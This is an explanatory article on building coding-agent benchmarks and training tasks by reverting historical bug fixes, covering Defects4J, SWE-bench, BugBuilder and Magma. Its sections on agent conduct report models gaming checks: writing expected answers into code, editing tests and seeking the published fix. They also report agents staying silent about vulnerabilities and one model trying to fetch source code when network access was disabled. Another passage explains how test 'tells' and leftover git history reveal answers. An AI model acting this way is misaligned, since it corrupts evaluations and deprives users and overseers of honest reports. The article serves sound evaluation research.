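# Reintroducing historical bugs by reverting their fixes, and models that remember the fix

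## What a reverted bug is and why it is used to test AI agents

A reverted bug is a real bug from a program's past that someone has reintroduced by undoing its fix. Researchers and AI companies use such bugs to test and train coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The bugs are realistic because working developers made them and later thought them worth fixing. The developers' fix also serves as a reference solution. However, most of the projects that supply these bugs are public, so a model's training data may include the fix.

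### Repositories, commits and fixes

Developers keep a program's source code in a repository, a folder of files together with the history of their changes. Most projects manage this history with a program called Git, and many publish their repositories on the website GitHub.

A commit is a recorded set of edits, which may change a single line or hundreds of files, along with an author, a date and a short message about the purpose. Commits form a chain, so anyone with a copy of the repository can restore the project to its state after any commit.

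A diff shows the difference between two versions of the code. It marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. It also gives the file and position of each change, so Git can automatically apply the edit or undo it.

Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with what the developers expect. Bugs that reach users are usually ones the tests did not detect, and developers often add a new test when they fix one.

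A fix commit is a commit that repaired a bug. One example comes from Django, a widely used framework for building websites in Python. Django's check on usernames accepted a name with a line break at the end. The fault lay in the last character of a text pattern: in Python a dollar sign matches the end of a text but also the spot just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only the very end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the repair, which makes this replacement in two places:

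```diff
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

Reverting the fix means applying its diff backwards, which brings back the dollar sign and the bug. A builder can do this in the current version of Django or use the pre-fix snapshot, which is the whole project as it stood just before the fix commit. The faulty lines are the same either way, but in the snapshot the surrounding code is also from before the fix. Builders sometimes undo only part of a fix commit, because developers often include other changes in it.

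### Bugs written by hand and bugs generated by machine

A test builder who does not want to search a project's history for bugs has two alternatives. One is to write each bug by hand, which gives close control over its location and how hard it is to spot, but takes skilled labour and relies on one person's idea of a plausible mistake. The other is to generate bugs automatically in bulk, either by rule (swap a plus for a minus, delete a condition) or by instructing a language model to break something.

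Software-testing researchers relied on substitutes for real bugs long before language models could write code. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014), who introduced *Defects4J*, a database of 357 real bugs from five Java programs, wrote that researchers commonly used faults planted by hand or "mutants" made by rule because real bugs are hard to extract and reproduce. Language models can make bugs too, but when Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, simply told a model to introduce them, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as changing a variable from 0 to 1, though better instructions help. Wei and colleagues also describe BugPilot, a system in which agents try to add a feature and break something by accident, which is closer to how people produce bugs.

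### Measuring repair and bug finding

Repair is the most familiar use. In SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from resolved problem reports in 12 Python projects, a model receives the report and the pre-fix snapshot and must write a code change. As OpenAI explains, two sets of hidden tests then determine whether the change succeeds. Fail-to-pass tests fail while the bug is present and pass once it is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, so they catch a repair that breaks something else. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) applies a similar rule to 75 Python bugs. Each bug's tests had to fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one, and its public report became the task description.

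Bug finding is harder to score because the agent gets no bug report. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) has 200 tasks, each from a real fix in a different open-source web application. The agent gets the code, the running application and a request that names only an area of the product. It has to notice the misbehaviour before it can repair it, and this was the biggest obstacle. In *Active-SWE* (2026), the agent also gets no report and may face several bugs at once. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) describes a two-model pipeline for security flaws. One model reviews a snapshot of the code from before the fix, with no hint of the flaw. The other compares the findings with the description of the real vulnerability and judges whether acting on them would have substantially reduced the problem.

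Past bugs are especially useful where no tool can detect a bug automatically. A logic bug makes software break its own implicit rules, often without crashing, so whoever builds a test needs another way to know the bug is there. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways to find logic bugs with language models, including historical ones, and reports that the simplest methods worked best.

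The record of fixes does not include every real bug, though. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, took 20 projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that were already present and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best agent run found 20.8% of them. For every model, at most 8.1% of its findings matched a bug on the list, but a panel of models later checked a sample of the unmatched findings and confirmed 84% as real bugs. A builder can safely count the known bugs that an agent missed, but should not score every unmatched finding as a false alarm.

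### Training agents

Wei and colleagues at Meta used reverted changes to train one model in two roles. In the first, it damaged a project and wrote the files needed to prove the damage. In the second, it tried to repair the result. The outcomes of both roles fed back into its training. The instructions for causing damage came in several versions. In one, the model had to remove substantial pieces of code. In another, it had to read the project's history and undo selected past changes, patching whatever else was needed to keep the project running.

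A random mixture of code removal and reverted historical changes produced the best repair agent on 1,231 tasks from two benchmarks. Removal alone came second, and the unguided instruction came last. Wei and colleagues attribute the result to the more realistic and varied bugs that reverted changes provide. They did not test reverted changes alone, so the result supports including them in a mixture but doesn't show how well they would work by themselves.

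### Watching what an agent does with a flaw

The remaining use of reverted bugs is to test how an agent behaves when it comes across a flaw outside its assigned task. The builder watches whether the agent reports the flaw, ignores it or exploits it. Published tests cover parts of this behavior.

*CheatBench* (2026) takes twenty tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another collection of real software problems, and tells the agent that each is a work test for a job interview. The agent has access to the project's history and GitHub. A model then reads the log of the agent's actions and judges whether the agent deliberately looked for the existing fix. This design needs real bugs because an invented bug would have no published fix to find.

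*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what agents do when they meet a flaw in the course of other work. The researchers cut out a piece of code at the site of a known past vulnerability in a real C or C++ project and asked agents to write the missing part. Similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one version of the task and flawed in the other. When it was flawed, the share of secure results fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points across five models, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. The agents seldom told the user about the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 raised it in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable results, Claude Opus 5 did so for 5.9%, and the other three models never did. Yet three of the models, when asked to review what they had just written, identified the bug about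 70% of the time, so failing to recognise the bug explains only part of why agents didn't report it. Not all of the flaws in the similar code were historical, because where most of that code was already safe, the researchers rewrote it by hand to follow the insecure pattern.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) examines whether models report flaws or exploit them. The flaws were real defects in the automatic checkers of nine programming problems, which rejected valid solutions or relied on wrong test data. Eight models exploited the situation in 23.6% of runs, by writing expected answers directly into the code or editing the tests. When Gomez added a tool for reporting defects and a written policy against such tricks, the rate fell to 5.3%.

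A reverted bug could replace those checker defects. The builder would leave it in a file that the agent has to read for an unrelated task, then record what the agent does. This possible use combines existing designs, but the results above come from a somewhat different kind of flaw.

### What a model may already know

A model may have learned about the project, the bug or the fix, and a builder should distinguish between these. In the Django example, learning about the project means learning how Django arranges its files and what its releases changed. The bug is that the username check once accepted a final line break, and the fix is that the developers replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`.

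Familiarity with the project is mostly harmless, and any experienced developer has it, but it can reveal part of the solution. In one task that OpenAI examined, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later Django release had added an `edit_only` parameter, which the hidden tests required but the task description did not specify. Knowledge of the bug does the most damage to tests of bug finding, because the bug is what the agent is supposed to find. In repair tests, the agent usually has a description of the bug anyway, so the main worry is knowledge of the fix.

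Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce specific training text that it could not have worked out from the prompt. Contamination means that a test's problems or answers were in the model's training data, whether or not the model can recall them. OpenAI compares contamination to giving students the questions and answers before an exam, which improves their scores even if they don't learn the material by heart. A model that cannot recite a fix may therefore still have been trained on it.

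A model can produce the same output through ordinary skill as it would from memory. A programmer who has never heard of the Django bug but knows how Python treats a dollar sign in a regular expression would probably also write `\Z`. When a repair is short and there is one natural way to write it, matching the reference fix (the developers' own repair) is weak evidence of memorization. Reproducing the exact wording of a comment from the fix that appears nowhere in the prompt is much stronger evidence.

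An agent can also find the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists project histories, leftover files and configuration files among the places where solutions have leaked. It counts these leaks as "solution contamination", using "contamination" more broadly than above. Builders can close most of these routes, although doing so doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Sun and colleagues disabled network access, and every attempt to fetch the original source code failed, although GPT-5.6 Sol tried in half of its runs.

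### The trade-off

A reverted bug's public history shows that the bug is authentic, but it also means a model may have read about the fix. A builder recovers the bug from the report, the diff, the new test and the discussion among developers, all of which a model developer may also collect for training. This risk is real for the Django bug, since Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the fix when OpenAI gave it only the task's identification number.

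*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a related dilemma in evaluating coding agents. Publishing the tasks and solutions lets others repeat the work, but future models may then recall or look up a solution instead of working it out. Secrecy helps less with reverted bugs than with newly written ones because the fixes were already public, though a test's builder can still hide which bugs it includes. A bug in an obscure project is also as real as one in Django, and fewer people will have written about it.

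In tests of repair and bug finding, remembering the fix raises a model's score without any gain in ability. In training, it would earn the model a reward meant for working the problem out. A test of conduct can go wrong even if the model gains nothing from knowing the answer. If a model knows that Django repaired its username check years ago and then finds the old dollar sign in an up-to-date copy of the project, it has reason to suspect that somebody put the bug back. Such a clue is called a tell, which is a feature of the test environment that lets a model infer that a flaw was planted or that it is being tested. The model might then report a flaw it would have ignored in ordinary work, and the test's builder would mistake its recognition of the planted bug for honesty.

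## Recovering a bug from the commit that fixed it

Bringing back a past bug requires a version of the program that has the bug, a version that doesn't, and a test that distinguishes them. A project's history usually contains all three, but they are seldom ready to use. Developers may have fixed the bug in the same commit that added a feature, or the old code may no longer install. Researchers worked out most of the procedure while building collections of Java bugs, years before anyone used such bugs to test language models.

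### Finding fix commits

Most projects keep an issue tracker, a website where users and developers file numbered reports. Developers who fix a bug usually put the report's number in the commit message, so a script can find these commits. To build Defects4J, Just and colleagues treated a commit as a candidate if its message cited a report or a report cited the commit, and they dropped commits that changed no source code.

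The label "bug" is not always reliable. Just and colleagues found that developers also applied it to documentation errors, faulty tests and broken build settings. To build *Bugs.jar*, a collection of bugs from eight large Java projects, Saha, Lyu and colleagues searched for commits whose reports had the type "Bug". Automatic checks left 1,270 reproducible candidates. Two of the researchers then read each report and kept 1,158, so about one in eleven was not a bug.

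SWE-bench starts from pull requests, which are proposed changes, often several commits long, that other developers review before they join the project. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) kept a pull request if the project had accepted it, its text or commit messages linked it to an issue (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and it edited a file with a word like "test" in its path. These conditions also admit new features, because people file feature requests as issues too. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites an Amazon analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked by hand. In that analysis, 87% of the tasks were bug fixes, 9% were feature requests and 4% were restructuring, so a builder who wants only reverted bugs has to filter out the other tasks.

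### Building the versions before and after

The pre-fix snapshot and the fixed version both have to install and run, sometimes a decade after their developers wrote them. The libraries and build tools they rely on have changed in the meantime. Just and colleagues found that one family of Java libraries had switched from one build tool to another and back within ten years, and had also moved its source folders. They wrote build files by hand for each program to hide these differences.

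Jimenez and colleagues tried several ways of dividing SWE-bench's tasks among environments. A separate environment for every task was the most likely to install correctly but took too much manual work, and a single environment per project was incompatible with older versions. They settled on one environment per release, and read each release's documentation to find the right Python version, libraries and installation command.

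Builders have since automated much of this. According to the survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), recent work increasingly takes the settings from a project's own continuous-integration files, the instructions GitHub follows to build and test each new change. Other builders give the job to an agent. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which collects tasks in 20 programming languages, an agent that could run commands and react to errors set up only about 20% of repositories with one attempt at each.

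A bug can also stop being reproducible when its environment changes. The Defects4J maintainers have retired ten bugs because newer versions of Java behave differently. They run every test in the Los Angeles time zone and warn that some tests fail unexpectedly in other time zones.

### Tangled commits

A tangled commit mixes a bug fix with unrelated changes, often new features or refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Reverting the whole commit would bring the bug back, but it would also remove any new features and undo any refactoring.

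A commit that fixes a bug can also include changes that are not part of the fix. In one commit to Jackson Databind, a Java library that converts data to and from JSON, the developers renamed a method from `_hasCustomValueHandler` to `_hasCustomHandlers` and updated the code that used it. They also added a check on the keys of a map, and only this check fixed the reported bug.

In *BugBuilder*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues compared 809 fix commits with the versions that the Defects4J team had trimmed by hand, and found changes unrelated to the bug in 379 of them (47%). Of all the lines that the 809 commits changed, 37% were unrelated to the bug. The share ranged across projects from 4% in a Jackson module for XML to 53% in Commons CSV, a library for spreadsheet-like files. All of these projects are written in Java, and Defects4J only includes bugs that a single commit fixed, so the rates could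 be quite different elsewhere.

Minimization means cutting a fix commit down to the changes that repair the bug. For Defects4J, people do this by reading each diff. Just and colleagues give a reason for minimizing that applies to any comparison of the faulty and fixed versions. If the fixed version also has a new feature, a test written for that version can fail on the faulty one merely because the feature is missing.

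### BugBuilder's search for a minimal fix

Jiang and colleagues built BugBuilder, a program meant to replace the human reader. It takes the versions before and after a fix commit, along with the tests for each.

1. It looks for refactorings with an existing detection tool and repeats them on the older version. In the Jackson example, the older version now has the new method name but still has the bug.
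2. It lists the differences that remain between this adjusted version and the fixed one.
3. It applies every possible combination of these differences and tries to compile the result.
4. It keeps a combination if all the old tests still pass and if at least one new test, which failed before the fix, now passes.
5. If several combinations survive, it uses two rules to choose between them.

The third step can take a lot of computation because *k* separate changes have 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 combinations. Ten changes, for example, give 1,023 versions to compile and perhaps test. BugBuilder reduces the number by treating the addition or removal of a whole line as one change.

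The final rules are needed because the smallest combination that passes the tests may be only part of the repair. Developers often correct the same mistake in several places but write a test for just one. BugBuilder therefore keeps the larger combination when its extra changes repeat an edit in the smaller one. When the extra changes are of a different kind, it keeps the smaller combination, provided the tests run all the code in question. If more than one combination remains, it returns no result.

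BugBuilder produced a fix for 350 of the 809 commits, and 334 of these were identical to the handmade ones. The other 16 all contained more changes than the handmade versions. Jiang and colleagues examined them and concluded that four included something unnecessary, while in the other 12 cases the handmade fix had left out part of the repair. By that count, 99% of BugBuilder's fixes were right. Jiang and colleagues were judging their own tool, but counting only exact matches still gives 95%. The greater limitation is that BugBuilder produced no fix for 57% of the commits, which a builder would have to trim by hand or abandon.

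The 12 incomplete fixes matter to anyone who reverses a fix from Defects4J. In Commons Codec, for example, developers corrected the same mistake in several similar methods, but the handmade fix covers only one of them. Reversing it would give an agent one faulty method beside several correct ones, making the bug easier to spot than it was for the original developers.

### Three ways to restore the bug

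A builder can restore a bug by checking out the snapshot from before the fix, by reversing the minimized fix in the fixed version, or by replaying the commit that introduced the bug.

SWE-bench uses the pre-fix snapshot. GitHub records which commit each pull request builds on, and Git can restore every file to that state. The agent then works on code that really existed, including every other bug that was open at the time. Restoring the bug this way requires no untangling, but tangled changes can still cause problems in scoring. Jimenez and colleagues divided each pull request by file path alone. Changes to test files became the tests, and everything else became the reference fix, including any refactorings and extra features. The average reference fix edits 32.8 lines, and the largest edits 5,888.

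Defects4J reintroduces each bug by storing the minimized difference between the faulty and fixed versions and applying it to the fixed version. Refactorings and features from the fix commit stay in place, so the two versions differ only by the bug. If the original commit was tangled, however, the faulty version is usually one that no developer ever had. In the Jackson example, it would combine the new method name with the old faulty logic. Saha and colleagues also build their faulty versions from the fixed ones. A fix can also be reversed in much newer code, though later changes can interfere.

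Replaying the introducing commit works only for regressions, which are bugs that a change caused in something that used to work. A feature that was wrong from the start has no earlier working version, so there is no breaking change to replay. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) collects 200 regressions from Java and Python projects and records both the change that caused each one and the fix. It cites earlier studies in which regressions made up about half of the bugs in the Linux kernel and in Chromium, the project Google Chrome is built on.

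One of their regressions comes from jsoup, a Java library that reads web pages and XML. The same line went through three forms:

```java
String elName = endTag.name();                          // original
String elName = endTag.normalName();                    // with the bug
String elName = settings.normalizeTag(endTag.tagName);  // repaired
```

The second form converted the name of every closing tag to lower case. XML is case-sensitive, so the closing tag `</FOO>` no longer matched the opening tag `<FOO>`. The original line would have caused the opposite mismatch whenever a user had set the library to convert names to lower case, so the developers did not restore it.

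Reversing the fix in jsoup restores the bug by turning the third form back into the second. The builder cannot apply the introducing commit's diff to the repaired code, because the line it replaces is no longer there. The builder would have to check out the introducing commit instead, which gives older code than the pre-fix snapshot and includes the other changes that commit was meant to make.

In other regressions, the introducing commit and the fix touch different code. Developers of overthere, a library for running commands on remote machines, changed one method so that it escaped percent signs. They overlooked an outdated check in another method, which still caused the rest of the program to escape them again. The fix removed that check. Reverting the fix restores only the check, whereas the introducing commit made a sensible improvement to the first method and caused the bug by leaving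 the check in place.

Finding the commit that introduced a bug is also difficult. Davies and colleagues (2015) name large commits, unrelated changes and long gaps between a bug's origin and its repair as the main obstacles. The effort is most worthwhile if the agent's task is to review the change that caused the bug. For other tasks, it is better to start from the fix commit, which is easier to find and leads to the same fault.

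### Confirming the bug with tests

The builder has to show that tests can detect the restored bug. Jimenez and colleagues install the pre-fix snapshot, add the test files from the pull request and run them. They then apply the rest of the pull request and rerun the tests. They keep a task only if at least one test changes from failing to passing.

Some tests fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. Just and colleagues found that most of the program versions they examined failed some of their own tests even after the fix, so they removed those tests before looking for tests that exposed the bug. Other tests are flaky: they pass on some runs and fail on others without any change to the code. Saha and colleagues ran the tests on each faulty version ten times to make sure that the bug appeared consistently.

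SWE-bench tasks also have a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests, but these come only from the test files that the pull request edited. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends the approach to other languages, runs the full test suite three times: on the snapshot, with the new tests added, and with both the new tests and the fix. It discards a pull request if any test passes on the second run and fails on the third, because the fix may have broken something.

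A builder who reverts a fix can check the result by running the full test suite. The tests that expose the bug should start failing, and all other test results should stay the same. If other tests start failing too, the revert has probably removed more than the fix.

Even tests that behave correctly on both versions can be unfair to an agent. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that one of its models did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other valid repairs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. In one task from the code checker pylint, the tests import `get_annotation`, a function the developers created as part of their solution. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such tests but missed this one.

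In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the pull request fixed three bugs in the same function. The tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Reverting such a fix would bring back all three bugs, and a builder who thought there was only one might count an agent's discovery of the others as false alarms.

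Estimates differ on how many tasks have such defects. Brand and Denain put the rate in SWE-bench Verified at between 5% and 10%. OpenAI's later review found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it covered, or about 82. That is already 16% of the full set of 500, and the review did not cover the other 362 tasks.

### Defects4J's rules and growth

A bug now has to meet five conditions to enter Defects4J:

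- The project's issue tracker has a report of the bug, and the message of the fix commit cites it.
- Developers fixed the bug in a single commit.
- The fix changes source code, and not only documentation, settings or tests.
- The maintainers have removed unrelated changes by hand.
- At least one test fails before the fix and passes after it, regardless of chance or the order in which the tests run.

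The collection had 357 bugs from five programs in 2014, and 395 bugs by the time Saha and colleagues described Bugs.jar in 2018. It now has 854 usable bugs from 17 projects, including 174 from Google's Closure Compiler. Just and colleagues designed the software to make it easy to add more bugs from a program already in the database, and most of the steps are automatic. But a person still has to trim fixes that are tangled with other changes, and Jiang and colleagues see this as the reason the collection has stayed fairly small.

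### A worked example: Django's username validator

The Django bug from the previous section is small enough to follow from start to finish. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported the bug and proposed a new pattern that began with `\A` and ended with `\Z`. The developer who took on the repair found that `\A` and the existing `^` behave identically here, and changed only the end of the pattern. SWE-bench includes the fix as task `django__django-11099`. Without its tests, the diff is:

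```diff
--- a/django/contrib/auth/validators.py
+++ b/django/contrib/auth/validators.py
@@ -7,7 +7,7 @@
 class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
@@ -17,7 +17,7 @@
 class UnicodeUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

(Some unchanged lines are missing here.) If the builder saves the complete diff as `fix.diff`, the command `git apply -R fix.diff` applies it backwards to the fixed version. In both classes, the reversal makes this change:

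```diff
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
```

The bug is now back. A name that ends in a line break, written `\n` in Python, shows the difference between the two patterns:

```python
>>> import re
>>> bool(re.search(r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z', 'trailingnewline\n'))
False
>>> bool(re.search(r'^[\w.@+-]+$', 'trailingnewline\n'))
True
```

Django's own tests use the same name. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of the test file from Django 4.2, has one test for each class. Shortened, the test for `ASCIIUsernameValidator` reads:

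```python
def test_ascii_validator(self):
    invalid_usernames = ["o'connell", "jean marc", "trailingnewline\n"]
    v = validators.ASCIIUsernameValidator()
    for invalid in invalid_usernames:
        with self.assertRaises(ValidationError):
            v(invalid)
```

The test checks that Django rejects every name on the list. With the dollar sign, Django accepts the last name without an error, so the test fails. Restoring `\Z` makes the test pass. The test for the other class behaves the same way, so the builder has two fail-to-pass tests. Tests of unrelated features in the same file, such as the minimum password length, can serve as pass-to-pass tests.

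BugBuilder works only on Java, but its rules are easy to apply here. If each replaced line counts as one change, there are three combinations: the first class, the second class, or both. Repairing either class alone makes one of the two tests pass, so all three combinations pass the testing step. The rule about repeated edits then correctly selects the repair of both classes. A builder who looked only for the smallest change that made a test pass would have stopped after one class. Reversing only that half of the fix would leave the correct pattern in the other class, a few lines away.

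The example also shows how much a bug report can reveal, since Grosse's proposal is almost the whole repair. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* excludes a bug if its report contains any line that the reference fix added, but this report would pass because its proposed pattern starts with `\A`, while the pattern in the fix starts with `^`. Brand and Denain do not regard such hints as a flaw, since real reports often suggest a repair. That is reasonable if the aim is to imitate ordinary maintenance work, but a builder who wants to know whether an agent can work out the repair by itself should remove the suggestion.

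The diff matches the code as it was when the diff was written. In Django 4.2, the same two lines use double quotation marks instead of single ones, so Git could not apply the old diff there without edits.

### Packaging the task without later history

The agent should receive the faulty code and any description the task requires, but not the fix or the tests that expose the bug. SWE-bench provides each task as a Docker image, a package containing the code and the software needed to run it. The project inside is set to the commit that the pull request with the fix builds on.

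Restoring an old commit changes the files in the project folder but doesn't delete newer commits, which Git keeps in a hidden folder called `.git`. Jimenez and colleagues copied the original repositories with all their commits, branches and tags, so that later changes by the projects' owners could not break a task. These copies also contain the fixes. Unless the builder removes the fix, an agent can run `git log --all` to list every commit and then print the one that repaired the bug.

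Bugs.jar makes the answer even easier to find. Saha and colleagues store each faulty version as a new commit directly on top of the fix, so an agent can find the repair by going back one commit. They also put information about the developers' patch in a hidden folder beside the code. This layout helps researchers see exactly how each faulty version came about.

The simplest remedy is to delete the `.git` folder and start a new history with a single commit, but the agent then loses the older history, which developers routinely consult to find out why a line was written as it was. Some Python projects also get their version number from Git's tags, and without the tags they will not install unless the builder sets the number by hand.

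With a pre-fix snapshot, the builder can keep the earlier history and cut off the rest:

```
git branch task <pre-fix commit>
git clone --no-local --single-branch --branch task original agent-copy
git -C agent-copy remote remove origin
```

The first command gives the old commit a name, and the second copies only that commit and the ones before it. Without `--no-local`, if both copies are on the same disk, Git may carry over every stored commit, including later ones that no branch in the new copy refers to. The last command removes the link to the original.

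When the builder reverses a fix in the fixed version, the fix commit stays in the history even if later commits are cut off. Using `git revert` also adds a commit whose message identifies it as a reversal. A better method is to keep the history only up to the pre-fix snapshot and add the faulty version as the next commit. That commit contains only the unrelated changes from the original fix commit, so the repair appears nowhere. If the fix commit had no unrelated changes, the faulty version and the pre-fix snapshot have the same source code, and the builder can use the snapshot.

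Files outside the history can also contain the answer. A fixed version may include the tests added with the repair or release notes that mention it, and a newer copy of the same library may be installed elsewhere in the image. Before releasing a task, a builder can search the entire image for a distinctive line from the fix, which in the Django example would be the pattern ending in `\Z`.

### How many bugs survive

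Most candidates fail at some point along the way. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* started with 501 bugs from BugsInPy, an existing collection of Python bugs, and ended with 75. It gives a reason for every loss:

| Reason for removal | Bugs |
|---|---:|
| Project includes parts that need compiling from another language | 209 |
| No public issue linked from the fix commit | 129 |
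| Environment could not be set up | 49 |
| Tests did not fail and pass as expected | 16 |
| Already used while developing the study | 10 |
| Report contained a line from the fix | 6 |
| Starting instructions too long | 6 |
| Report too long | 1 |
| **Total removed** | **426** |

The first, third and fourth reasons all concern building and running old code, and together they account for 274 bugs, more than half of the collection. That is a large loss, given that other researchers had already gathered these bugs and identified tests for them. The 129 bugs without a linked issue were unusable because the issue served as the task description. A test of bug finding gives the agent no description, so someone building one could have kept many of these bugs.

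Benchmark builders who start from raw project history lose even more candidates. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests. Of these, 11,407 resolved an issue and changed test files, and 2,294, about 2.5% of the original set, remained after the tests were run. Django's 16,914 pull requests yielded 850 tasks. Saha and colleagues identified 9,196 bug fixes and could consistently reproduce 1,270 of the bugs.

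*SWE-rebench V2* began with 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 repositories. Requiring a linked issue as well as tests cut the number of candidates almost tenfold. To recover many of them, the dataset also includes pull requests without an issue, using task descriptions generated from the pull request and its code changes. Because these descriptions are based on the fix, they may reveal more about it than a user's report would.

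## Putting an old bug into the current version of a project

Forward-porting puts an old bug into a later version of the project by undoing its fix there. For the Django username bug, this takes about a minute. The old diff no longer applies to Django 4.2, but a builder can replace `\Z` with a dollar sign by hand. Other bugs take days because developers may have moved or rewritten the code around the fix, or added a second safeguard elsewhere that makes the old mistake harmless.

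### Reasons to use the current version

One copy of a current program can hold many old bugs at once. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) introduced a collection of past bugs for comparing fuzzers, which are tools that run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it fail. Two earlier collections of real bugs, BugBench and Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, used old releases and averaged fewer than two known bugs per program. Magma has 118 bugs in seven programs, or about 17 each.

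In a current version, developers have fixed the other bugs they know about, whereas a pre-fix snapshot still has every bug that was open at the time. The newer code may still contain new, undiscovered bugs.

A shared codebase also saves work and storage. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that produces training tasks in bulk, some of them by undoing old changes. All tasks from a project run in the same environment, with the same up-to-date libraries, so nobody has to work out how to install a ten-year-old release. The environments for 50,000 tasks from 128 Python projects take up 295 gigabytes, whereas Yang and colleagues estimate that a separate environment for each task, as in SWE-bench, would need 50 to 150 terabytes.

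Paina and colleagues got many bugs into one codebase without editing it by pinning each project at a single date and collecting bugs that developers fixed later. It is difficult to show that a bug already existed on that date, so they gave a model the fix and a read-only copy of the project. The model compared the old file with the repaired one, searched for later commits that might have introduced the faulty code, and ran the old code where necessary. Every bug found this way is surrounded by its original code. But the method only works for bugs that existed at the same time, and the code gets older as the builder waits for fixes to accumulate. Forward-porting can combine bugs from different years, but it produces an odd mixture of old faults and new code that a model might detect.

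### Magma's procedure

Magma's seven programs are widely used open-source projects written in C or C++. They include the image library libpng, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database SQLite. Hazimeh and colleagues put each bug in by hand:

1. Read the project's bug reports and choose a bug that affects its core code.
2. Find the commit or commits that fixed it.
3. Decide which of the changes to undo.
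4. Undo them in the latest version.
5. Work out the exact condition under which the bug does damage, and write it as an expression that is either true or false.
6. Insert a check of that expression just before the faulty code.

The third step resembles minimizing a tangled commit, but with two further complications. One commit may fix several bugs, in which case undoing all of it would add bugs that the builder is not tracking. A fix may also span several commits, for example because the first repair missed some unusual cases. If the builder undoes only one of these commits, the others may still prevent the bug.

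For 34% of the bugs, the fix touched more than one block, function or module, which Hazimeh and colleagues considered too complex for a simple automatic method. The researchers also relied heavily on developers' discussions in the bug reports, which often explained what the code was supposed to do and when it went wrong. Manual work was fast enough to be practical, as two undergraduates with no background in software security added more than 60 bugs to three programs in one semester.

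### Recording when a bug is reached and triggered

Magma's inserted check is called a canary. Hazimeh and colleagues illustrate it with a division that fails if either of two numbers is zero:

```c
magma_log(42, (a == 0) | (b == 0));
uint32_t x = c / (a * b);
```

Whenever the program gets to the first line, the canary records that the input has reached bug 42. If `a` or `b` is zero, it also records that the input has triggered the bug. Many inputs run a faulty line without causing harm, so reaching a bug is usually much easier than triggering it.

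One of Magma's bugs in libpng shows how large the gap can be. The code multiplies the width of an image by its number of colour channels, adds one, and later divides by the result. For an ordinary colour image with three channels, a width of 1,431,655,765 gives

3 × 1,431,655,765 + 1 = 4,294,967,296 = 2<sup>32</sup>.

The largest number that fits in 32 bits is one less than this, so the result wraps around to zero and the program divides by zero. The same line handles images of almost any other width safely. Only three of the seven fuzzers that Hazimeh and colleagues tested triggered this bug.

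The canaries stop recording once an input triggers its first bug. If that bug overwrites part of the program's memory, it may set an unrelated number to zero and appear to trigger a second bug that the input could not have triggered otherwise.

A canary can also give the bug away. Many fuzzers favour inputs that send a program down a path it has not taken before, so a canary written as an `if` statement would guide them towards the bug. Magma avoids this by writing the condition's result to memory every time, whether it is true or false. This does not hide the bug from an agent that reads source code, because the call to `magma_log` sits directly above the faulty line. A builder who tests such agents should keep the canaries in a separate copy of the program and replay the agent's inputs there.

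### Inputs that confirm the bugs

Undoing a fix does not guarantee that the bug can still occur. To prove that it can, the builder needs an input that triggers it, which serves the same purpose as a fail-to-pass test. Hazimeh and colleagues took these inputs from public bug reports where they could, and otherwise ran fuzzers to look for one. They obtained inputs for 54 of the 118 bugs. For the rest, they read the code to check that an input could in principle reach the bug and meet the condition that triggers it.

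In ten 24-hour runs on each program, the seven fuzzers together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43. A bug that no fuzzer triggered may be hard or, because of later code changes, impossible to trigger. Hazimeh and colleagues therefore recommend using only the 54 confirmed bugs to measure a fuzzer's performance with confidence.

The same caution applies to agents. Suppose a builder plants a bug without confirming that it can cause harm, and an agent reads the code and correctly concludes that no input can make it do so. A scoring rule that requires the agent to report the bug would count this correct conclusion as a failure.

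### What goes wrong as the code changes

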